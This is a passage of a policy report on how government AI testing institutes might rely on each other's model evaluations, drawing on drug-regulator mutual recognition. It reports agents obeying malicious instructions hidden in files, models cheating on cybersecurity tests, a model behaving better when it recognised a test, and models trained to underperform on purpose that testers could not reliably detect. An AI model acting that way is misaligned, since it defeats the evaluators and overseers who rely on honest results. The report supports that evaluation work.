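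A sensible compromise is for a regulator to rely on others to inspect most foreign factories while keeping a few inspectors of its own in practice. They can inspect domestic plants and join visits by neighbouring regulators, which WHO recommends as a way to build trust. Spargo reports in *Gambia panel recommends Maiden Pharmaceuticals be held culpable for cough syrup deaths* that the Gambian parliamentary committee that investigated the deaths wanted the agency to check manufacturers' backgrounds, including by visiting their factories. With thousands of medicines on the market, the agency could visit factories only for the riskiest ones and would have to assess the others from documents.

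Instead, in October 2023 The Gambia exempted medicines from countries with a "stringent regulatory authority" from registration. The exemption wouldn't have let in Maiden's syrups, because India has never had that status. But it applies whether or not the regulator in the country of origin has approved the medicine, so a European company could send The Gambia a syrup that no European regulator had approved for sale. A board member of the Gambian agency objected that importers would no longer have to submit a file with details such as the active ingredients and test certificates. Without that file, even skilled staff at the agency have much less to assess.

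## How government AI institutes test models together today

AI institutes test what advanced models can do, such as break into a company's network, and whether the models' safeguards work. Most institutes can't keep a model off the market. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models. Usually no licence depends on an institute's results, so institutes have had less reason than drug regulators to decide when one can use another's result.

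### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

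In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the same ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names and are now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

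The network exists to exchange knowledge about testing and agree on good practice. The American government also has national aims for it. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

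None of these announcements commits a member to accept another's test results or to test a model at another member's request. They also don't mention auditing institutes before they joined. PIC/S is also non-binding, but it audits every applicant.

In February 2026 the members published the points they agree on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should decide what to measure before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. The members hadn't agreed on how much information to share or how closely reports should follow a common template.

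### The network's three joint exercises

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the tests | How they judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Comparison with reference answers |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | An AI judge and people |
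| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Two unnamed models | Safe behaviour in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two AI judges and people |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Hacking challenges | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Whether the model found a hidden string of text |

The three institutes chose Llama for the pilot because its developer, Meta, lets anyone download it, so they could all test the same model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) explains that the members wanted to compare methods, and used benchmarks that were probably too easy to show much about the model.

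On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the model got 96.4 percent right in the American test and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one. Its apparent error rate was almost three times as high in the Singaporean test.

The teams exchanged code and records and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs used different methods to pick out the final answer and different limits on how much the model could write. If a model works out that the answer is 42 but reaches the length limit before stating it, the program marks it wrong. After the teams corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

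On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately used different prompts.

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |

The American team got a higher score this time because it had put more work into its prompt, not because anyone had made a mistake. A government that received only the British score would underestimate what the model could do. The American score alone might lead it to overestimate how well the model does for a user who types a simple question.

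In the language exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran all the tests (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a slightly different computing environment affected the results.

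An AI model judged every answer, and people at the institutes then judged the answers in the languages they knew. When the verdicts differed, the human one counted. They differed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin.

Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test needs and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

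National law also affected the verdicts. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Two institutes could therefore correctly apply their own laws to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts, much as the FDA and a foreign regulator can disagree about a plant that makes penicillin.

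**The agent exercise.** An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate projects that the network published in July 2025.

In the project on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent would read. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks and the other in about 23 percent.

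The AI judges did worse than in the language exercise. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with the human annotators about 23 percent of the time on average, and the other about 28 percent. Sometimes an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the task, but some AI judges passed it.

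The human verdicts were an imperfect standard too, because annotators disagreed about cases such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. The annotators discussed these cases as they arose, but the members concluded that they should have agreed on the rules before the test.

In the cybersecurity project, the British, European and Australian teams used two sets of hacking challenges, 119 in all. They ran a common baseline to make sure their setups were consistent, then changed one condition at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one of the two models perform worse and barely affected the other.

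They also found faults in the tests. One challenge referred to a file that didn't exist, which made four out of ten attempts fail. In another, the agents couldn't download a file that a person could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The search was crude, and a better model might have found a way around many of the faults. But an institute whose test computers had different network settings could have recorded higher scores for the same models.

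The United States is not listed as a participant in the language or agent exercises. But it did send a representative to the July 2025 meeting where the network released the agent results, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The cybersecurity teams also used CAISI's version of one set of challenges.

### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

In April 2024 the British and American AI institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to UK AISI. That August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

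The US and UK institutes published their first joint test on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calls the work a "pre-deployment evaluation". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" of biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards.

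They did much the same with OpenAI's o1 and published the results on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. That report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biology, cybersecurity and software development, and has separate sections for British methods and British results. This is more useful to another institute than a single blended score would be, because it can see which institute found what and judge each set of tests separately.

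The latest joint test covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. The institutes were too late to test the model before its release, but they could still warn people before anyone could run it on their own computers.

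The testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers had given the model a way in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that nobody was defending the network. In a separate set of 41 tasks, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 in none.

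Each institute also tests models on its own. In 2026, UK AISI published cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 news article, leading developers agreed to submit new models to CAISI before release, but the US government didn't disclose the details of those agreements. So a foreign institute can't find out from public sources how much access CAISI gets or how long it has to test.

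### What the bilateral agreements cover

UK AISI has signed several other agreements. In May 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to work together on good practice and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security. UK AISI's summaries of these agreements, and of its 2024 agreement with the United States, don't mention either side using the other's results in place of its own tests. As summarized, the agreements resemble the letters that the FDA exchanged with European officials in 2003, which allowed them to share information but didn't require anyone to act on it.

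One private proposal came closer to the single audit that device makers can have. Scale AI said in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that developers could test a model once, using methods the company would develop with the American institute, and share the results with institutes in other countries. Sharing would be voluntary, and the proposal didn't oblige the other institutes to accept the results.

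### Why two competent testers get different results

In the pilot's reading test, Llama's American and British scores differed by more than nine points because the prompts were different. A gap that large can change which of two models looks better. For example, a model that scored 78 with the basic British prompt would rank above Llama if both models got that prompt, but below it if Llama's score came from the American test.

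NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance for testers, recommends grading every model's answers the same way. But testers who want to measure the most each model can do may need a different prompt for each one, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

Other choices can matter as much as the prompt.

**Number of attempts.** Suppose Kimi K3's true chance of completing the simulated attack is 10 percent. An institute that makes ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰). If two institutes make ten attempts each, there is a 45 percent chance that one reports that the model can complete the attack and the other reports that it never did, even though neither made a mistake.

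Institutes also have to decide how to count attempts. If a model solves a challenge in 30 percent of attempts, one institute might report a 30 percent success rate. Another might give the model ten attempts and count the challenge as solved if any of them works, which would happen 97 percent of the time. The choice matters when a model solves a challenge in only some attempts. In one set of hacking challenges from the agent exercise, this happened on 49 percent of the challenges for one model and 57 percent for the other.

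**Computing effort.** A model usually does better if it can work for longer. In the agent exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) hardly helped, but those were 2025 models, and one of them tended to repeat plans that had already failed. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising the limits changes both how capable agents appear and how fast they seem to be improving. An institute that keeps an old limit to save money may therefore underestimate newer models.

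Many institutes now use AI judges to grade models' answers because people can't read thousands of them. A Canadian study done for the country's AI institute, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), found that judges disagree in different ways depending on the kind of harm and the safety criterion. Two institutes therefore couldn't make their results comparable with a single correction for a strict or lenient judge.

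Two institutes may test different versions or configurations of a model under the same name. Cloud companies sometimes serve a compressed version of a model or limit how much text it can take in. One institute may test a model with its safeguards on and another with them off. A developer may also keep changing a model until its release, so an institute that gets early access may test a version the public never uses. Downloading the model, as the pilot teams could with Llama, removes some of these differences, but the most capable models usually aren't available for download.

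A model can cheat on a test, for example by looking up the answers online. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. If one institute reads the test records and rejects answers obtained by cheating while another counts them, the second will report that the same model is more capable.

With good records, testers can see most of these differences. NAAIMES advises testers to keep everything the model and any AI judge wrote, along with the model version, the company that served it, the test code and the settings. An institute with those records could check another's work more thoroughly than the FDA can check a European inspection, because it could rerun the grading.

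The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, though, or how to test agents and safeguards, which matter a great deal for hacking and other misuse. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute also argues that testers should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons. That is sensible, but it means outsiders would find it hardest to check results for the most dangerous abilities.

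### Joint visits, not recognition

This work most resembles the joint visits in PIC/S, which let inspectors compare how they judge the same factory. In the pilot, three institutes ran the same test on the same model, got different scores, and read each other's records until they understood why. Seah and colleagues write that the agent exercise was mainly about methods, not what the models could do.

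Recognition would mean that an institute decides not to test a model for some danger because another institute has already done so. No institute appears to have announced such a decision. The network also has no equivalent of the capability assessments that the FDA carried out before it used European inspections. Its exercises compared tests and did not require anyone to decide whether an institute was good enough to rely on.

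The members relied on each other's work within the exercises. Canadian annotators graded answers that Singapore had collected, and Kenyan and Korean staff helped analyse hacking tests that other institutes had run. This is real trust, but a mistake would only have spoiled a research paper. A mistake could do much more harm if a government relied on another country's test to decide how to respond to a dangerous model.

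In these published tests, the United States has also compared its methods with only two other members. It worked with Britain and Singapore in the pilot, and with Britain alone in the later joint tests. The other members have had less chance to see how American testers work, although several of the most capable models come from American companies and CAISI tests them before release.

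## What made reliance possible, and what AI testing would need

The main arrangements between drug and device regulators differ in how much one regulator accepts from another and in who checks the work first.

| | 1998 US–EC annex | PIC/S | 2017 US–EU annex | MDSAP | WHO listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a regulator trusts | Inspection reports, normally with their conclusions | Whichever members' reports it chooses | The facts in inspection reports | Audits by recognized organizations, mostly private | A listed regulator's work in named functions |
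| Common standard | Criteria under seven headings, two definitions of GMP | PIC/S guide to GMP or an equivalent, 78-item checklist | Seven criteria, one definition of GMP | ISO 13485 plus national rules | WHO's benchmarking tool and performance evaluation |
| Who assesses | Each side assesses the other | Fellow members | Each side; the FDA draws on European audits | The regulators jointly | WHO |
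| How often | Once, over three years | On joining, with later reassessments | Before recognition, then an audit every five to six years | Every year | Before listing |
| What they share | Full reports | Reports, if members agree | Full reports, within 30 days | Full reports and graded faults | No guaranteed reports |
| Who decides | Importing regulator, normally following the report | Each member | Importing regulator | Each regulator, under its own law | Importing country |
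| How reliance ends | The authority comes off the joint list | The member stops using the reports | One side suspends the authority, with written reasons | The regulators withdraw recognition | The country stops using the list |

### Conditions that mattered

Regulators routinely rely on each other's inspections only after someone has examined the inspectorate. When the FDA tried skipping this step during the pandemic, its staff had to judge each inspection report separately and used very few.

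The relying regulator also needs the evidence behind a conclusion. The Gambian agency needed to know how Maiden's factory tested its solvents, which an export certificate for the syrups wouldn't have shown.

Assessments need funding, and they get finished sooner if there is a penalty for missing the deadline. The 1998 transition had neither extra funding nor a penalty for delay, and it lapsed. The FDA met the 2017 annex's final deadline, which carried the threat of termination, though by then American law on trade secrets had also changed.

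A regulator must also be free to skip work that another regulator has already done. National law was the main barrier to this among PIC/S members.

Most arrangements leave the final decision with the relying regulator, but there is weaker evidence that this is necessary. Inside the EU, one country's conclusion about a factory is valid in all the others, and the system works. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005) point out in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* that the European Commission and the Court of Justice can enforce this recognition. No court can make AI institutes accept each other's conclusions, so each institute would be wise to keep the final decision.

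Identical procedures turned out not to matter much, since the FDA recognized inspectorates in 28 countries without them.

### Managed mutual recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer call these arrangements "managed" because governments attach conditions to recognition and keep checking afterwards. They describe four things that governments can adjust:

- **Prior conditions:** how similar the two systems must be before recognition starts.
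- **Automaticity:** how much checking remains after that.
- **Scope:** which products or activities recognition covers.
- **Later guarantees:** monitoring, ways to settle disputes, and the right to withdraw.

Governments whose systems aren't yet similar enough for full reliance can start with a narrow scope and accept few results automatically, then expand both as they learn more.

The 2017 annex closely resembles this advice. It limits acceptance to the facts in a report, leaves out vaccines for now and requires regular audits. One success doesn't prove the theory, but the annex is a useful guide for AI institutes, which have even less evidence about each other than the FDA had about European regulators.

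The same article distinguishes trust, which exists between people, from confidence, which rests on knowledge of how an institution works. Two testers who spend a month comparing code may come to trust each other, but that trust is lost when one of them changes jobs. To have confidence in each other, the institutes would need a written assessment that a newcomer could read and check.

The article also adds American regulators' reluctance to the usual explanations for the failure of the 1998 agreement. American trade officials pushed for the agreement, while the FDA and the workplace safety agency obstructed it where they thought it might compromise their missions. The evidence that the FDA lacked resources is stronger, but reluctance would have made the shortage worse. AI institutes should probably write their own terms for reliance rather than leave them to trade or foreign ministries.

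A sensible start would be for institutes to rely on each other's factual findings about models that anyone can download. If one institute doubts another's result, it can rerun the test without asking the developer.

### A minimum standard for tests and reports

If A tests a model for B, A could follow B's methods, or the two could agree on common ones. The European Commission faced a similar choice in its trade agreements. According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, it concluded in 2004 that recognizing each other's tests without aligning the underlying standards had proved unattainable. Without common standards, testers have to learn a separate one for every country, which uses up much of the saving. MDSAP covers five countries' rules, but most of its audit tasks come from one international standard.

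AI institutes therefore need a common core, to which each country can add tests for its own languages and laws. The international network's guidance already covers record-keeping. A minimum report would need to include:

- the exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the access that the testers asked for and what the developer refused;
- the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limit;
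- the grading method, with full records that another institute can regrade;
- any sign that the model cheated or recognized the test;
- the risks that the testers left out;
- the findings, kept apart from the institute's judgement of the risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, includes a version of the rule on access. It would make the largest AI developers hire licensed outside evaluators, who would have to describe any material limit on what they could see. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators looked and found no danger or lacked the access to look.

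Separating findings from judgement follows the 2017 annex. B can accept a finding such as "the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts" as fact. The judgement that "the model poses little risk to companies" depends on which companies are meant, and B may know its own companies better.

The standard should also set a minimum testing effort. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Sixty failures in sixty attempts would lower the upper limit to about 5 percent. This calculation accounts only for chance, so it doesn't rule out that the model failed because the testers wrote a poor prompt.

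### An audit checklist for institutes

An AI version of the PIC/S checklist could reuse many indicators on law, conflicts of interest and quality management, but would need new ones for security and access to models. Here are five sample items.

| Topic | Sample item | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The institute can share a finding with recognized partners without the developer's permission | Laws, access agreements, a case in which a developer objected |
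| Independence | Nobody who designs, grades or approves a test has a financial interest in a developer or is discussing a job with one | Signed declarations, staff interviews, records of people who stepped aside |
| Staff | The institute has enough specialists to finish its planned tests before the results go out of date | Test plan, completed tests, staff numbers for each risk |
| Security | The institute protects unreleased models and dangerous test material, and can detect copying | Access logs, an outside attempt to break in, reports on past breaches |
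| Model access | The institute gets the version and depth of access that each test needs, and records every refusal | Requests compared with what developers supplied |

An institute could look well staffed by planning very few tests, so the common standard should list which risks to test for in each major model.

An institute that fails in one area could still qualify in others. If it has good cybersecurity testers but no biologists, others could recognize only its cybersecurity tests, much as the FDA limits what it accepts from Slovakia. But an institute that can't protect dangerous material shouldn't receive any, however good its testers are.

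Auditors should also watch at least two tests and pay most attention to what the testers do when a model fails a task. Competent testers check that the files the model needed existed and that its tools worked before they conclude that it lacked the ability.

AI auditors can also give an institute a model with a hidden ability and see whether its testers find it. An equivalent test would be hard to run in a drug factory. In an exercise that UK AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Repeating such exercises across institutes would give a rough miss rate for each one, which drug regulators have never had for their partners.

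### Secrets, deadlines and alerts

**Trade secrets and dangerous findings.** AI institutes face a harder version of the FDA's problem with trade secrets, because a test record may contain instructions for doing harm as well as a company's secrets. The developer's access agreement may also bar the institute that ran the test from showing the record to anyone else.

The simplest remedy is a standard clause in access agreements that names the partner institutes allowed to see results. For the most dangerous material, B's staff could read the records at A's office. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose similar limits on the people who audit their compliance, including banning copying and requiring them to read documents on site. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, but UK AISI and CAISI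 aren't regulators, so they may not qualify.

**Fixed reply times.** The 2017 annex allows up to 30 days to send a report, which would be too slow for AI. Moonshot, for example, planned to let people download Kimi K3 just 11 days after its release. Two working days to acknowledge a request and five to send the records might be practical if the institutes have settled the legal terms in advance.

**Alerts.** The annex in the Official Journal of the European Union requires each side to warn the other proactively about defects, recalls, falsified drugs and potentially serious shortages. AI institutes would need to warn each other about newly found ways around a model's safeguards, leaked test questions and errors in results they had already shared.

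Current American proposals suggest how fast alerts could be. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk. Alerts should go directly between the institutes that run the tests, to avoid another surprise like the Chiron suspension.

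An audit every five or six years suits drug inspectorates because their methods change slowly. A yearly review would be more sensible for an AI institute, whose tests can become too easy within a year. An extra review would also make sense if the institute lost most of its specialists in a particular risk.

**A right to test for oneself.** The FDA can insist on inspecting an Irish factory because it can keep the factory's drugs out of the United States. Most AI institutes can't block a model from any market. One institute's promise that another may run its own test is of little use if the developer won't give the second institute access, so contracts or law must also bind developers to the arrangement.

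Ending reliance may also come too late to help. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call the right to withdraw the "nuclear option" and note that technology can make it hard to use. Their example is satellite television, which a government can't easily block. Downloadable models pose the same problem, because if B stops trusting A a month after release, people in B's country already have the model.

### Why a model is harder to test than a factory

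**Model versions change within weeks.** A factory that British inspectors visited 18 months ago is probably much the same today. But a developer may alter a model in the week between A's test and the model's release, or change its safeguards afterwards without renaming the model. The FRONTIER Act would have the government define which changes are substantial. Institutes could attach each result to one version and repeat a small part of the test on any later version. If the score changed, they would stop relying on the old result.

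**Results depend on effort.** UK AISI found that agents look more capable when given higher computing limits, so failing a task at one budget doesn't mean a model would fail at a larger one. Institutes could test at several budgets and report how the score rises. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, B shouldn't treat A's result as the model's limit.

Testing bodies can share evidence that a model did something much more easily than evidence that it didn't. If one body sends the record of a model breaking into a test network, another can check that it happened, but if the first body's testers never got the model to break in, the second has to ask how hard they tried. The same is true of drug inspections, where a report of a dirty filling line is stronger evidence than a report of no problems.

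**Models may recognize a test.** Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use well above chance, but not as well as people. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test could make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic saw signs of this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes wrote that it seemed to be being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

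More realistic tests help, but the other remedies require enough access to read the model's reasoning, examine its internal signals, or train it briefly on correct answers. In UK AISI's December 2025 exercise, this training brought out the abilities models had hidden. An institute that can only send questions and read answers can't do any of this, so its report should give less reassurance.

**Some institutes depend on developers' consent for access.** CAISI, for example, gets early access to models through agreements with developers. An institute in this position may hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a developer whose next model it will need to test. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to demand access to general-purpose models and fine a developer that refuses. Until other institutes have such powers, they could at least publish which developers gave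 them access, how much and for how long.

### Public institutes and private evaluators

An institute that wants to use others' results may soon have to deal with private evaluators as well. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on them, but with very different controls.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private evaluators who register and certify themselves | Private organizations with a government licence | Developers, outside evaluators they hire, and the AI Office |
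| Control over evaluators | No licence or government standards | Government can revoke the licence | No general licence; the AI Office picks its own experts |
| Who can block a dangerous model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The European Commission |

To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an organization would submit its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A Commerce Department official would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The organization would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Act would also create a power to issue emergency orders, according to BillTrack50, a service that summarizes legislation.

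Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a model, the government would have to show a court a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

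One risk of licensing is that a government that chooses the evaluators can also use them against a company it dislikes, and Hashim thinks Anthropic drafted its bill with that fear in mind. But that risk is a reason for court review and published reasons, which could restrain the licensing office while still limiting who can call themselves an evaluator. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

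Licensing would let B, the foreign institute, assess the licensing office once, just as Korea can use MDSAP reports without examining each auditing organization. If evaluators only register, B would have to assess each one before using its reports. The June 2026 draft of the American bill made CAISI responsible for licensing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The version introduced in July gives that role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. CAISI would have been the easier choice for foreign institutes, because they already work with it.

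King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing because it avoids writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, an advocacy group, likes the idea of licensed organizations competing to improve their methods, but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. Competition could also make evaluations less rigorous, because developers would choose their own evaluators, as device makers do under MDSAP. A licence would set a minimum standard, but evaluators would still have an incentive to do little more than meet it.

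The licensed evaluators' reports may also leave out what B most wants, which is test results showing what a particular model can do. The evaluators would mainly judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring are adequate, which is more like auditing a factory's quality system. B could use such a report to learn how a developer handles risks, but it would still need test results from A or its own staff.

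The EU combines public and private testing. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The EU's design is the strongest of the three for checking a suspicious result, but the outside evaluators have no common licence that a foreign institute could examine.

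The American rules are still proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement. Others in the industry have objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States may act first, since the Illinois legislature has passed its own requirement for independent audits. The federal draft built on that idea, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

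### One institute decides whether to use another's test

Suppose institute A has spent two weeks testing an unreleased model for biological risk and sends its report to institute B. B's government wants to know within ten days whether to warn its laboratories or ask the developer for stronger safeguards. B has three biologists, who couldn't repeat the whole test in that time.

B first checks whether A is recognized for biology. Auditors assessed A last year, watched it run two tests, and gave it a model with a hidden ability, which A found. B then compares model versions and learns that the developer changed the model after A finished, so B goes through A's findings one at a time.

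| A's finding | What B does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 210 of 300 laboratory questions correctly | Accepts it for the version A tested, and repeats 60 questions on the released one | The model has changed |
| The model failed all 12 planning tasks, with five attempts at each | Repeats the tasks with more attempts and a higher computing limit | A failure depends on effort |
| Safeguards blocked 495 of 500 harmful requests in English | Accepts the five that got through as real, and tests its own language | Safeguards can be weaker in other languages |
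| A's biologists graded 400 answers as harmless | Regrades 40, chosen at random | Grading involves judgement |
| The overall risk is low | Makes its own judgement | This is a decision, not a fact |

With 60 questions, B can detect only a large change. If the true score is 70 percent, chance could move the result by about 12 points in either direction, so B would notice a jump to 90 percent but could easily miss a rise to 75. Regrading is more sensitive. If A's biologists were wrong about one answer in ten, a sample of 40 would have a 98.5 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. If they were wrong about one in 50, the chance would be only 55 percent.

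Suppose B confirms A's scores and grades, but in B's tests the model succeeds at one planning task on the twentieth attempt. A reported its five attempts accurately, so B can't say it made a mistake, but B no longer agrees that the risk is low. B alerts A within a day, sends the record of that attempt through a secure channel and asks the developer for stronger safeguards. A can then check the record and tell every other institute that used its report.

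If A had found the success itself, B could have read the record, ruled out cheating and advised its government the same day, instead of repeating the task, which would only have caused delay.

Now suppose A's agreement with the developer lets A send only a one-page summary. B can't regrade anything or see how hard the testers tried. The summary is like a drug certificate from an inspectorate whose reports B can't read. It may help B decide what to test first, but it shouldn't replace a test.

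### Why institutes should keep some duplicate tests

The FDA can give up second inspections because its investigators have thousands of other plants to visit. There are far fewer leading AI models, and a single missed danger could affect every country where people use the model. A second check is therefore worth more for an AI model than for a plant, and testers who skipped it would have fewer unexamined models to turn to.

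Duplicate tests also reveal faults in the methods. In the network's pilot, Singapore's scoring errors were discovered because Singapore ran the mathematics test itself instead of accepting the American score.

This benefit shrinks if the institutes all use the same code, because they would share the same mistakes. When two institutes test the same model, they should both run a small common set of tasks to check that their equipment gives the same results, and then each use its own methods for the rest.

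Duplicate testing does have drawbacks. Specialists are scarce, and a developer with three weeks before a release can't accommodate ten institutes that each want two weeks for testing. Every extra copy of a dangerous test or an unreleased model is another that could be stolen. Having two or three institutes test for each risk seems a reasonable compromise, with the others relying on their reports and testing only local languages and uses.

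The institutes could cut back on second tests once these stopped changing decisions, but they would need a lot of evidence. If 20 pairs of tests produced no important disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 percent. Getting that upper limit below 5 percent would take about 60 pairs, which is six years' work at ten pairs a year, and by then the models and methods would have changed greatly. The institutes could learn the same thing faster by testing models with hidden abilities, because auditors can prepare dozens of them and know the right answer to each.
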